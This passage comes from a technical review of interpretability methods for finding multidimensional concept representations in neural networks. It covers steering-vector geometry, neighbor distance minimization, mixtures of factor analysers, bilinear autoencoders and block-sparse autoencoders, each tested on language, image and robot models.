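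According to this account, the axis alone doesn't show which sectors are helpful. Suppose three concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) in a plane. The difference (1, 1) could be one unit of each of the first two concepts or 1.41 units of the third. A sideways push could help in one case and hinder in the other, although the axis is the same.

The team tested 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. Shrinking the sideways part of the steering vector made the target concept appear only at higher steering strengths, but kept the text coherent for longer. In Gemma, prompts with similar axes did not need similar steering strengths (correlation −0.03). Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither is specific to it. Any vector can be split into a part along an axis and a part at right angles to it, and one would also expect a correlation near zero if some unmeasured property of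 the prompt determined the outcome.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) gives another explanation. It finds directions in which tiny changes to a steering vector cause large, erratic changes in behaviour. These directions account for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, but steering along them alone reversed the intended effect on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. The paper measures the curvature of the model's loss, not of a concept's representation.

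These accounts could all be right about different concepts, since the cylindrical hypothesis concerns turning a concept on and the weekday experiments concern moving between ordered values. But they make different predictions. If a curve causes straight steering to fail, the failure should occur at about the same point on the path for most prompts, where the path is furthest from the curve. If overlapping concepts cause it, the point of failure should vary between prompts, even those with similar axes.

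### The cost in labels

Computing a straight steering vector requires two sets of examples, one with the concept and one without. Fitting a curve also requires examples of the values in between, whose order must be known. KANSteer used 4,000 training images per concept, from five descriptions with 800 random seeds each. SMDS requires a numerical label for each input and can only choose from a predefined list of shapes.

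The number of centroids needed grows quickly when concepts interact. Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the activations for every combination of mean and standard deviation by adding the separate curves for the two concepts. Controlling both would therefore require examples of the combinations. With five values per concept, two concepts would need 25 centroids and three would need 125.

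Weekdays and ages are convenient because their order is obvious and short templates can isolate them. Wurgaft and colleagues name sycophancy and persuasion as future targets, but these have no agreed scale of values to label and would show up over many tokens rather than in a single answer. The team expects that fitting these shapes without labels would make the approach much more widely usable.

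## Dividing activation space without labels

Three newer methods don't need the labels that curve fitting and distributed alignment search rely on, and they aren't limited to the single directions of an SAE. Neighbor distance minimization divides activation space into orthogonal subspaces. A mixture of factor analyzers covers the space with regions, each with its own directions of variation. A bilinear autoencoder replaces the linear latents of an SAE with quadratic ones.

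### Cutting the space into independent parts

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, by Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn, starts from the observation that some features exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it can't be "cat", and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it can't be Bob. Features that never occur together can share a small subspace without interfering, but those that often occur together would interfere, so it helps a network to keep them at right angles.

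Huang and Hahn checked this by training a small ReLU autoencoder, of the kind Elhage and colleagues had used, to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20. For each input, each group had a 75% chance of having one active feature and otherwise had none. After training, directions from different groups were orthogonal, directions within a group overlapped, and the network reconstructed 94% of the variance. The separation weakened when each group was inactive 75% of the time, because features from the two groups then rarely occurred together.

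Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) tries to recover such groups from activations alone. Like distributed alignment search, it learns an orthogonal matrix R. It cuts each rotated activation Rx into S pieces and minimises the distance from each piece to the most similar piece of another activation:

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖xₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − xₘ⁽ˢ⁾‖, where m is the nearest neighbour of n in subspace s

It isn't obvious that this should separate the groups. Suppose one group has three mutually exclusive features that lie 120° apart in a horizontal plane, and the other has two that point up and down. Every activation is the sum of one feature from each group, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives approximate distances for 10,000 activations.

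| Cut | Shape of the pieces | Sum of average neighbour distances |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal plane and vertical axis | Three rays; a line | 0.00025 |
| Vertical plane through one feature, and the remaining horizontal axis | A filled rectangle; a line | 0.008 |

With the correct division, all the points lie close together on a few lines. The wrong division combines strengths from one group with strengths from the other, which spreads the points over an area and leaves each one much further from its nearest neighbour.

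The objective also has an interpretation in terms of information. The distance between neighbouring points indicates how spread out a distribution is, and therefore its entropy H. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the entropies of the pieces lowers their total correlation, the amount of information that they share:

C = Σₛ H(x⁽ˢ⁾) − H(x)

This argument is only approximate, since entropy depends on the logarithm of the distance and NDM minimises the distance itself. But it gives a reason to use NDM even if real features don't form neat exclusive groups.

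NDM sets the number of subspaces by merging, since R does not determine it. It starts with small subspaces of equal size and regularly scores each pair by its estimated mutual information divided by its combined dimension. It merges pairs whose score exceeds a threshold and stops when none do. On the 40-feature network, this produced two six-dimensional subspaces that matched the two groups almost perfectly. With 160 or 400 features, the rotation sometimes got stuck and left a few subspaces mixed.

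### Tests on GPT-2 and larger models

For GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn started with 32-dimensional subspaces and ended with 11 to 13 subspaces per layer. They tested these on two tasks that earlier researchers had traced through the model. One is the task with Mary and John. In the other, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a year after 1732. They chose five cases in which the location of some piece of information was known, such as the starting year at layer 9, and replaced the activation in one subspace at a time with its value from an altered prompt. Replacing the activation in one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points, while doing the same in any other subspace lowered it by at most 5.4.

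They summarised such results with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if a single subspace accounts for the whole effect. They regarded values above 0.6 as good. Because a large subspace could score well just by containing a little of every kind of information, they also divided each effect by the subspace's dimension or by its variance. The table shows averages over the five tests.

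| Measure | NDM | Clusters of SAE latents | PCA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Effect per dimension | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Effect per unit of variance | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Average of all three | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

NDM's lead over the SAE clusters comes entirely from the two adjusted measures. Both methods concentrated the information about equally well, but with the SAE clusters it tended to be in the larger subspaces. The NDM score is also the highest from the 24 configurations that Huang and Hahn compared on the same five tests. The 24 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 and averaged 0.63, so the average configuration still beats the SAE clusters, but by about half as much.

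To interpret a subspace, the pair looked for other texts whose activations point in a similar direction within it. For one occurrence of the word "a" at layer 4, they found four interpretable subspaces, which held the current token, the previous token ("under"), the position in the text (around 118), and the topic (licences and permission). Each subspace held the same kind of information on other inputs, so it is more like a variable in a program than like an SAE latent, which stands for one value. Some of the small subspaces had no clear interpretation.

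For larger models, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict facts the model has memorized. One prompt contains "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", followed later by "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can answer "Physics" from memory or copy "Literature" from the prompt. Without intervention, Qwen2.5-1.5B copied the prompt's answer about 60% of the time. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name prevents the model from answering from memory, and replacing only the first prevents copying. When they replaced the layer 11 activations in a 256-dimensional subspace with those from the prompts without usable memory, Qwen copied the answer every time. Using activations from the prompts that prevent copying made no difference in this subspace. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, mainly affected copying. Gemma 2 2B also had subspaces that affected one process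 but hardly the other, whereas the baselines usually affected both. Nobody has traced these mechanisms in detail, so we can't check whether NDM found the right subspaces or only useful ones.

NDM is not trained on the model's output, so its training doesn't favor the dormant pathways that can mislead distributed alignment search. Its main limitation is the size of its subspaces, which start with 32 dimensions and so can't isolate a plane for weekdays or a single direction for sentiment. Because the subspaces are orthogonal, the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small hold at most 24 of this size. NDM also assumes that superposition occurs only within subspaces, not between them. This assumption failed in one of the toy networks, which had four groups of features but only ten dimensions and stored two of the groups in overlapping directions.

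### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, don't require the same directions to be meaningful everywhere. They use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s that describes data as many overlapping Gaussian clouds, each stretched along a few directions. The probability density of an activation x is

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

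where πₖ is the share of activations in region k, and μₖ is the region's centre, or centroid. The columns of Wₖ, called loadings, span the directions in which activations vary within the region, and Ψ is independent noise in each coordinate. According to this model, an activation arises by choosing one region, starting at its centroid, moving some distance along its loadings and adding noise.

The team trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with ten loadings per region. They placed the centroids by K-means clustering on 4 million activations, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to maximize the likelihood of 100 million activations. The largest MFA for Llama has about 1.4 billion parameters, since each of its 32,000 regions has 11 vectors (a centroid and ten loadings) of 4,096 dimensions.

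Reading an activation takes two steps. The first is to calculate each region's responsibility rₖ, the probability that the activation came from that region. The second is to estimate the activation's coordinates zₖ along the region's loadings. Together they give the reconstruction

x ≈ Σₖ rₖ(μₖ + Wₖzₖ), where the rₖ add up to 1

For example, suppose two equally common regions have centroids at (4, 0) and (4, 4) and noise with a variance of 0.25. The first region has the loading (0, 1) and the second has (1, 0). The activation (4, 2) is equally far from both centroids, but it lies along the direction in which the first region varies, so that region's responsibility is 99.8%. The estimated coordinate is 1.6, less than the true offset of 2, because the model treats part of the offset as noise. The activation is therefore described as "region 1, plus 1.6 along its loading". With ten loadings,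 one could rotate the axes within a region without changing the density, so only the subspace the loadings span has a definite meaning.

Some regions are narrow. One in Llama contains the token "National", and its loadings separate sports leagues from government bodies and historic registers. Others are broad, such as a film and fiction region whose loadings separate fantasy, television and detective stories. With many regions, Gemma's mostly followed particular tokens, while most of Llama's remained broad even with 32,000 regions.

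MFAs still fragment some concepts. Emotions, for example, occupy several neighbouring regions, including one for happiness and one for surprise. The team used a language model to compare 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours and found that 61% shared a theme with at least one of them. Researchers who want the whole concept still have to regroup its regions, although the distances between centroids make this easier than with SAE latents.

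The team also measured how much of each reconstruction was interpretable, dividing the summed lengths of the pieces that made sense in context by the summed lengths of all pieces. The result was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs, using 50 activations for each. This gap probably overstates the MFAs' advantage. An MFA reconstruction has only two pieces, a centroid and an offset, and the centroid includes whatever all activations have in common, which an SAE stores in its constant vector. The criteria also differed, since people judged whether an MFA offset placed the activation among similar texts, while a language model judged whether an SAE latent's existing description fitted the context.

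### Localisation and steering

Shafran and colleagues tested MFAs on the part of the MIB benchmark that scores swaps of a named variable. A mask learned from labelled pairs selected which centroids and loadings to swap, as with SAE latents. The scores are percentages.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE latents | Neurons | MFA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70 | 72 | 70 | 86 | 84 |
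| Gemma, language | 56 | 59 | 58 | 64 | 70 |
| Gemma, country | 53 | 56 | 65 | 60 | 68 |
| Gemma, answer position | 78 | 65 | 82 | 80 | 92 |
| Llama, continent | 74 | 71 | 78 | 82 | 81 |
| Llama, language | 57 | 57 | 63 | 67 | 69 |
| Llama, country | 54 | 58 | 60 | 63 | 64 |
| Llama, answer position | 74 | 66 | 75 | 71 | 92 |

MFAs beat SAE latents on every variable and came close to DAS on most facts about cities. Their half-point lead over DAS for continents in Llama is weak evidence that they are better, because DAS scores two points higher in other published results for the benchmark. MFAs were far behind DAS and slightly behind neurons on answer position.

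An ablation in Gemma helps explain the pattern. Swapping only centroids gave almost the same scores for the facts about cities, but lowered the score for answer position from 80% to 39%. Continent, language and country therefore seem to depend on which region the activation is in, and answer position on where the activation lies within that region. So the local subspaces, the main addition to ordinary clustering, contributed almost nothing to the best results.

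To steer the model, the team moved an activation part of the way towards a centroid, from x to (1 − α)x + αμ. They sampled 250 centroids or SAE latents per setting and had the model continue the words "I think that". A second model scored the text for fluency and for how well it matched the description of the centroid or latent. The median score for MFAs was roughly double that for SAEs in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although MFAs did not do well at Llama's layer 8. In most settings, MFAs also beat difference-in-means vectors, which come from labelled examples. Telling the model what to discuss and ReFT-R1, which trains a steering direction on labelled examples, both worked better than any of the unsupervised methods. Increasing the number of regions did not consistently improve the results.

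Part of the advantage over SAEs may come from the type of intervention, since moving an activation towards a centroid probably keeps it closer to normal activations than adding a long vector does.

### One region or a sum of parts

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, object that an MFA chooses among concepts when it should add them. If one region's centroid is at (1, 0) and another's is at (0, 1), an activation that contains both concepts is at (1, 1). Responsibilities sum to one, so weighting the two centroids by them always gives a point on the line between them, such as (0.5, 0.5) when the responsibilities are equal. Equal responsibilities mean that either region is equally likely to have produced the activation, not that both concepts are present. To represent the combination, an MFA needs a third region at (1, 1).

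Fel and colleagues measured the effect on synthetic data in which every point is the sum of points from four shapes, chosen from 128. For each shape, they found the MFA region that best predicted its presence and checked how well that region reconstructed the shape's contribution. The average R² was 0.38, compared with 0.53 for a TopK SAE. The R² for whole data points levelled off near 0.47. There are about 10.7 million ways to choose four shapes from 128, so giving each combination its own region isn't practical.

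The MFA's subspaces were much better than these scores suggest. Fel and colleagues discarded the responsibilities, selected the few subspaces that best fit each data point and found the best sum of points from those subspaces. This raised the R² to 0.88. They call the procedure a heuristic because it contradicts the MFA's training assumption that each activation comes from one region.

MFAs thus did worse than SAEs on synthetic sums and better on the benchmark. These results are compatible because the synthetic data are sums by construction, following the model of Bhalla and colleagues, while real activations may be sums only in part. The benchmark is also less demanding. For this test, Shafran and colleagues trained the MFAs on the benchmark's own training prompts, which follow a few templates, so relatively few combinations occur and an MFA can have a region for each. Steering requires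 only one typical point for each topic.

The objection matters more for ordinary text, where language, topic, grammar and position can vary independently. A region for French articles about football can't reuse anything from a region for English articles about football, even if the model represents football identically in both. Testing whether parts of one region can be transferred to another would show how serious this limitation is in practice.

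### Latents that are quadratic

Until the ReLU cuts it off, an SAE latent is a linear measurement of the activation. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, multiply two such measurements:

z = (l · x)(r · x)

If l and r are the same direction w, the latent is (w · x)². Adding and subtracting squares of this form gives more complicated shapes, as in the following latents on a plane.

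| Latent | At (1, 0) | At (0, 1) | At (−1, 0) | At (0.71, 0.71) | Points with the same positive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁), as in an SAE | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | One line |
| x₁² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Two parallel lines |
| x₁² + x₂² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | A circle |
| x₁² − x₂² | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | A hyperbola |

A latent that computes the sum of two squared linear measurements responds equally to every point on a circle, or on an ellipse if the squares are weighted differently. Without the squaring, the sum is just a linear measurement along a third direction. In more dimensions, the shapes are ellipsoids and hyperboloids. Every quadratic latent has the form xᵀMx for some symmetric matrix M, and the eigenvectors of M with nonzero eigenvalues span the subspace that affects it. Researchers can therefore identify the subspace from the weights alone, then project activations onto it to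 plot the shape.

The autoencoder reconstructs the table of all products xᵢxⱼ, written xxᵀ, instead of x. For an activation with 1,024 dimensions, this table has over a million entries. Training avoids computing it, because the error depends only on the latents z, the length of x and a matrix K of dot products between latents:

‖reconstruction − xxᵀ‖² = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴

A sparsity penalty compares the average size of each latent across a batch with its root-mean-square size. The penalty is lower for latents that are large on only a few inputs, but unlike an L1 penalty, it doesn't push all their values towards zero. Training one of these autoencoders took 10 to 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

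A bilinear autoencoder can't distinguish x from −x, because both give the same products of coordinates. This helps when a network stores one signal in both directions along a line, since an SAE uses two latents for such a signal. But it loses information when opposite points have different meanings. For example, January and July would look identical if the months formed a circle centred exactly on the origin. The latent x₁² + x₂² detects this circle but doesn't indicate the position on it. Reconstructing the products for every point on the circle takes three quadratic latents.

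Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 groups of interacting latents at layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B. Most of the concepts were essentially linear, with one or a few directions extending from a cloud of near-zero activations, but about half of the groups also had nonlinear structure. For example, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, and uses of "new" formed a triangle. Both examples come from a figure of the most interesting cases, but the paper also plots randomly chosen latents.

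*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of latent in Qwen 3.5 0.8B. An atomic latent uses a single squared direction. A composite latent combines directions from a shared stock, about 16 on average, and a fully quadratic latent can combine any number of them. Across the layers tested, the fully quadratic version reconstructed activations best and the atomic version worst. Most composite latents needed no more than about five dimensions, while most fully quadratic ones used nearly all the available dimensions. Low-dimensional shapes appeared only when the researchers limited how many directions a latent could combine, so it is difficult to attribute the number of dimensions to the language model.

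Some of the composite latents separate uses of a single word. One is positive on the "for" in "for example" and negative on other uses of "for". Another separates "in" before a time from "in" before a place. A third arranges occurrences of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol.

In most cases, the bilinear versions reconstructed the products better than a TopK SAE with 32 active latents. This comparison favours the bilinear autoencoders, which can use far more than 32 numbers per activation because their latents have no cut-off and so are rarely exactly zero. Reconstruction was much worse in Llama 3.2 1B, where the number of latents was the same but the activations have twice as many dimensions and therefore four times as many products.

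The team also compared autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15% to 50%, but the subspaces covered by whole dictionaries agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Similarly, different sets of SAE latents yield similar coordinates on manifolds. For bilinear autoencoders, researchers can calculate the agreement exactly from the weights, without sampling text.

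Neither paper tested whether changing a quadratic latent changes the model's behaviour, and both leave this to future work. The evidence for bilinear autoencoders is therefore much weaker than for NDM or MFAs, although the plots are an easy way to find candidates to test.

### What each method assumes

The assumptions matter most when several concepts are present together. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part for the weekday and a part for the language of the text. NDM can separate the two only if they occupy orthogonal subspaces. It also assigns a value to the weekday subspace on every token, including the many unrelated to weekdays. An MFA doesn't need the parts to be orthogonal, but it needs a region for each combination of weekday and language that its ten loadings can't distinguish.

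A bilinear autoencoder requires neither orthogonal parts nor a single region, but it has to reconstruct

(a + b)(a + b)ᵀ = aaᵀ + bbᵀ + abᵀ + baᵀ

The last two terms mix the weekday with the language. Four concepts present together would produce four terms of their own and six mixed pairs, so a short sum of concepts becomes a longer sum of products. Latents that each represent only one concept can't reconstruct the mixed terms.

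For each activation, NDM uses all of its dozen or so subspaces, while an MFA typically uses one of thousands. If activations are sums of a few parts from a long list, the right number to use is between these two.

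## Block-sparse autoencoders

A block-sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a sum of points from a few small subspaces, chosen from thousands. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its decoder directions are grouped into blocks that switch on or off as a whole. Most blocks are off on any given token, but every coordinate of an active block can take any value, so the code is sparse across blocks and dense within them. For example, a block with two directions can represent the whole circle of weekdays, with Monday and Thursday at different coordinates in the same block.

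Fel and colleagues developed three versions, which they call block-sparse featurizers, and used them mainly on image models. Dalili and Mahdavi developed a version for language models, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA).

### The cost of switching on a block

Fel and colleagues derive the design from an assumed model of how activations arise. In this model, an activation is the sum of contributions from the concepts present in the input, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Each concept has its own linear subspace. With probability π the concept is present, and its coordinates are drawn uniformly from a ball around zero. Otherwise its coordinates are exactly zero. This distribution is called a spike-and-slab prior, where the spike is the probability concentrated at zero and the slab is the uniform distribution over the ball.

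Given an activation, we can ask which code is most probable. Gaussian noise makes large reconstruction errors improbable, and the logarithm of that probability falls with the squared error. The prior makes every present concept improbable too, but by the same factor wherever its point lies in the ball, because the slab is flat. Adding the logarithms shows that the most probable code minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

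λ = σ² log(vol × (1 − π)/π)

where vol is the volume of the ball. Suppose that π is 1%, σ² is 0.1 and the ball has a radius of 3. Switching on a three-dimensional block then costs 0.93, while switching on three single directions costs 0.64 each, or 1.92 in total. Moving around inside an active block costs nothing. This removes the reward that an L1 penalty gives an SAE for adding directions within a subspace it already spans.

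The exact value of λ means little, because the derivation compares the probability of being exactly zero with a probability density, and the density depends on the units of measurement. The form of the penalty is independent of the units but depends on the slab being flat. If large values are instead exponentially less likely than small ones, the penalty becomes the sum of block lengths used in the group lasso.

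### Choosing and reading the active blocks

Finding the best set of blocks for an activation is NP-hard, so practical versions approximate the best set. In all of them, a linear encoder gives each block a vector p of *r* numbers, where *r* is the block's width. A selection rule then turns p into the block's code z. The reconstruction is the sum of Dz over the active blocks, where the columns of D are the block's decoder directions.

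| Version | Encoder | Selection rule | Addition to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | p = Ex + a | Keep the *k* blocks with the longest p | None |
| Grassmannian | p = γDᵀx, with the columns of D at right angles | Keep the *k* blocks with the longest p | None |
| Group lasso | p = Ex + a | z = max(1 − θ/‖p‖, 0) p | λ times the sum of the lengths ‖z‖ |
| SASA | p = Ex | Keep the *s* blocks with the longest p | λ times the sum of the nuclear norms of DE |

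The Grassmannian version has no separate encoder, only one learned number γ that all blocks share. The group lasso version learns a threshold θ for each block and shortens every block that passes it. The example below has three blocks of width 2.

| Block | p | Length | Keeping one block | Group lasso with θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.85 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.32, 0.32) |
| B | (0.8, 0) | 0.80 | (0, 0) | (0.40, 0) |
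| C | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A TopK SAE with one active latent would keep the 0.8 in block B, because it compares coordinates one at a time. Coordinates in a block can be negative. If a ReLU removed the negative values, a block with two perpendicular directions could represent only a quarter of its plane.

The nuclear norm in SASA is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the block passes on each direction of its input. Penalising it shrinks directions that the block hardly needs, so a block with many dimensions can represent a feature with few. The penalty also discourages splitting a feature across blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a single feature that spreads evenly over a sphere in its subspace, with one active block per input. If two blocks divided the sphere between them, each would still need all the feature's dimensions, so the penalty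 would count those dimensions twice. They prove that, for a small enough λ, the solution with the lowest loss sends almost every input to one block, which spans exactly the feature's subspace. The proof does not cover sums of several features or show that training reaches this solution. In synthetic tests, the penalty reduced the effective dimension of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above the correct value of one, and left blocks for eight-dimensional features at 7.9.

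When a block is active, the length of z measures how strongly the concept is present, as the value of an SAE latent does, and the position of z within the block indicates which form the concept takes. As with the loadings of an MFA, the subspace has a definite meaning but its individual coordinates do not. Fel and colleagues therefore collect a block's contributions to many activations, run PCA on them and use the leading components as axes. For images, they colour each patch by its position on the first three components. In a block for rabbits' faces, the nose and the eyes get different colours.

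### Recovering known shapes

On the synthetic sums of shapes that MFAs reconstructed poorly, a single block recovered a shape's contribution with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, depending on the version. The best possible score was 0.99, and the TopK SAE scored 0.53. The SAE was bound to score lower, because the score matches each shape to one unit and an SAE's unit is a single direction. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* uses a fairer test, which regroups the SAE's latents first.

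The same data show how much the selection rule matters. SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 for finding manifolds in language models, also has multidimensional units but scored 0.71. Fel and colleagues raised this to 0.85 by allowing negative coordinates and selecting whole units by length.

### Description length

Real activations come with no list of true shapes, and reconstruction error can't settle which width is best, because wider blocks always reconstruct more. Fel and colleagues instead count the bits needed to send an activation to someone at a fixed level of accuracy:

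bits = which blocks are active + their coordinates + the remaining error + a share of the dictionary

With *G* blocks, of which *k* are active, the first term is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose *k* blocks from *G*. For 8,192 blocks of width 3 with 16 active, this is about 164 bits. The same dictionary has 24,576 single directions, and choosing 48 of them individually takes about 497 bits. Both codes also include 48 coordinates, so the block code is shorter only because it takes fewer bits to identify the active units.

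This saving shrinks if an SAE needs fewer active latents. Naming 16 latents out of 24,576 takes 189 bits, not much more than naming 16 blocks. The count also treats every combination of latents as equally likely, but latents that share a manifold often activate together, so a more efficient code could send them in fewer bits.

The team trained 288 featurizers on the final layer of DINOv3, an image model, with widths from 1 (an ordinary SAE) to 32. To decide how accurate the description had to be, they degraded the activations and measured the effect on other tasks. Image classification and segmentation barely got worse until R² fell to 0.8, while depth estimation needed about 0.9. At 0.8, the Grassmannian version gave shorter descriptions than single directions in every setting, and widths of 2 to 4 gave the shortest. For the vanilla version, the best width was between 1 and 3. Description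 length changed little near the best widths, and the team trusts the direction of the effect more than any particular width.

They also measured how many dimensions each block used. The average levelled off between two and four, even for blocks of width 16, and they conclude that concepts in DINOv3 are about three-dimensional. They used the stable rank, which compares the total variation in a block with the variation along its strongest direction and so gives little weight to weak directions. The effective rank, which they also report, was about ten for vanilla and Grassmannian blocks of width 16, and about three for the group lasso. "Two to four" is therefore better understood as the number of strong directions in a typical block than as the dimension of a concept.

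### Language models

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on GPT-2 small with 4,096 blocks of width 6, of which 20 could be active. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same number of decoder directions (24,576) and the same target for active coordinates (120).

| Measure | SASA | Best of the three SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption of first letters (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
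| Average absorption in ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Loss-recovery score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Automated interpretability score | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The "Lily" latent illustrated absorption. Full absorption is the share of cases in which none of the main latents for a word's first letter activates and another latent represents the letter instead. The concept families include weekdays, countries, colours and animals. To predict the member of a family, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the block that best detected the family, or up to six SAE latents, and trained a linear classifier on their values. The loss-recovery score is 100% if the model predicts text as well from the reconstructions as from the original activations, and 0% if it predicts as badly as it does when the activations are replaced with zeros.

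The member test supports the main argument for blocks, since a block that detects weekdays also tends to encode which weekday it is. The test may understate what the SAEs contain, because the six latents were the best at detecting the family, not at telling its members apart.

The absorption results are harder to attribute to the larger unit. The family test compares a whole block with a single SAE latent. Reducing the block width from 6 to 2 raised family absorption to 43.4%, close to the best SAE, so width clearly matters there. For first letters, the same change raised average absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%, while BatchTopK had 25.3%. Most of SASA's advantage over BatchTopK on first letters must therefore come from something other than the six dimensions. Training also differed slightly, as SASA used normalised inputs and learning-rate warmup and the SAEs used neither.

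SASA's reconstruction is worse, and the drop from 99.7% to 98.7% means that its errors do about four times as much damage to the model's predictions. The lower interpretability score may result from the design, because one description has to cover everything a block does. For example, one GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the block.

For Mistral 7B, SASA had 4,096 blocks of width 8, with ten active. Its rate of full absorption for first letters was 4.4%, compared with 17.0% for an existing SAE that Dalili and Mahdavi had not trained for the comparison. One block represented all twelve months in a ring, in calendar order, but other blocks also responded to months. Among the eight blocks that responded most to month names, the top two accounted for 67% of the activity, while the top 12 of 77 SAE latents accounted for 28%.

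They then changed Mistral's activations at layer 8, using the block that best separated month or weekday names from other text. They did this on prompts where such a name was likely to be the next token and on prompts where it was unlikely.

| Change | Probability of a month | Probability of a weekday |
|---|---|---|
| None, where a name is likely | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Removing everything in the block's subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
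| None, where a name is unlikely | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Adding the block's steering vector | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Adding twice that vector | 78.7% | 80.1% |

Steering with other blocks or with random vectors never raised the probability above 8.3% for months or 12.0% for weekdays. The block therefore strongly influences whether a month or weekday comes next, though some of this information must be elsewhere in Mistral, since removing the subspace only halved the probability. The steering vector is a single direction, so this experiment does not test the block's extra dimensions. Moving an activation around the rings tests them, and it changed the probabilities of individual month and weekday names.

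Larger units might also need less data, which would save time because computing Mistral's activations for a million tokens takes about 25 times as long as one training pass of SASA over them. In the simplified setting of a single feature, the number of examples needed to estimate a subspace grows roughly with the square of its dimension. An SAE that tiles the subspace with *N* latents needs on the order of *N* log *N* examples just to activate each latent once, and *N* can grow exponentially with the dimension. Nobody has shown a saving this large on a real model.

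Fel and colleagues doubt that blocks alone suit language or video, because blocks don't capture what carries over from one moment to the next. SASA has the same limitation, but its results show that blocks can still be useful for text.

### Light, pictures and robots

Many quantities that a model might represent in images vary continuously, and researchers can control them precisely. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a rabbit, a cow and a teapot, while varying the sun's direction and height. They searched DINOv3's blocks for ones whose contributions changed with the light in the same way for every object. One block tracked the amount of sunlight reaching the object, and another tracked the amount of shadow. The length of the sunlight block rose and fell with the true brightness at every height of the sun.

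Since the renderer supplies the true values, this is better evidence for an interpretation than a set of example images. It is weaker evidence that blocks are needed, because length is a single number and one ordinary latent might also follow brightness. But an SAE would have to use several latents to represent the position within the block, which separates brighter from darker regions.

The team also steered SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel, found the block that controlled the pretzel's appearance, and fixed that block's coordinates at different values during generation. The block's activations lay on a curved surface, so the team took these values from a grid fitted to that surface and generated one picture for each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar pretzels, and the same procedure worked for hats, men and coffee. The grid's axes had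 no obvious meaning. The team presented the pictures as evidence but did not measure their quality or run a matching experiment with an SAE.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) does make that comparison. It studies MolmoAct2, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, using about 52 million activations from 45,344 recorded episodes. Blocks of width 3 predicted quantities such as the position of the gripper better than single SAE latents did. Removing a block also moved the predicted position of the robot's arm further than removing a latent, as expected when a block contains three directions.

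In the steering test, the instruction names one of two objects, and the researchers change as few features as possible to make the robot reach for the other. The table gives the average number of features changed and, for new scenes, how much of the effect of full-activation replacement those changes reproduced.

| Where they intervened | Blocks | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, the noun in the instruction | 2.2 blocks, 84% | 3.5 latents, 82% |
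| Layer 7, patches of the camera image | 20.4 blocks, 85% | 36.3 latents, 97% |
| Layer 23, the token that leads to the action | 1 block, 99.7% | 1 latent, 98% |

A change usually takes fewer blocks than SAE features, which makes it easier to describe. But it takes more numbers, because each block has three coordinates. The totals are about 6, 61 and 3 numbers for blocks, against 4, 36 and 1 for the SAE. The SAE was also clearly more effective at layer 7.

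In the same study, one block was active when a robot recovered from a failed attempt. The study used this block to find the training tokens most closely associated with recovery. Excluding these tokens from fine-tuning removed the recovery behaviour, even though they made up less than 1.4% of the total.

### Concepts that still split or merge

A block with enough dimensions to represent a concept may still not learn the whole concept in training. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the Grassmannian version on 128 synthetic features, half straight lines and half curved shapes, with four present in each data point. They chose settings that favoured the method, with 256 blocks, four of them active, and a block width of 3, enough for any of the shapes.

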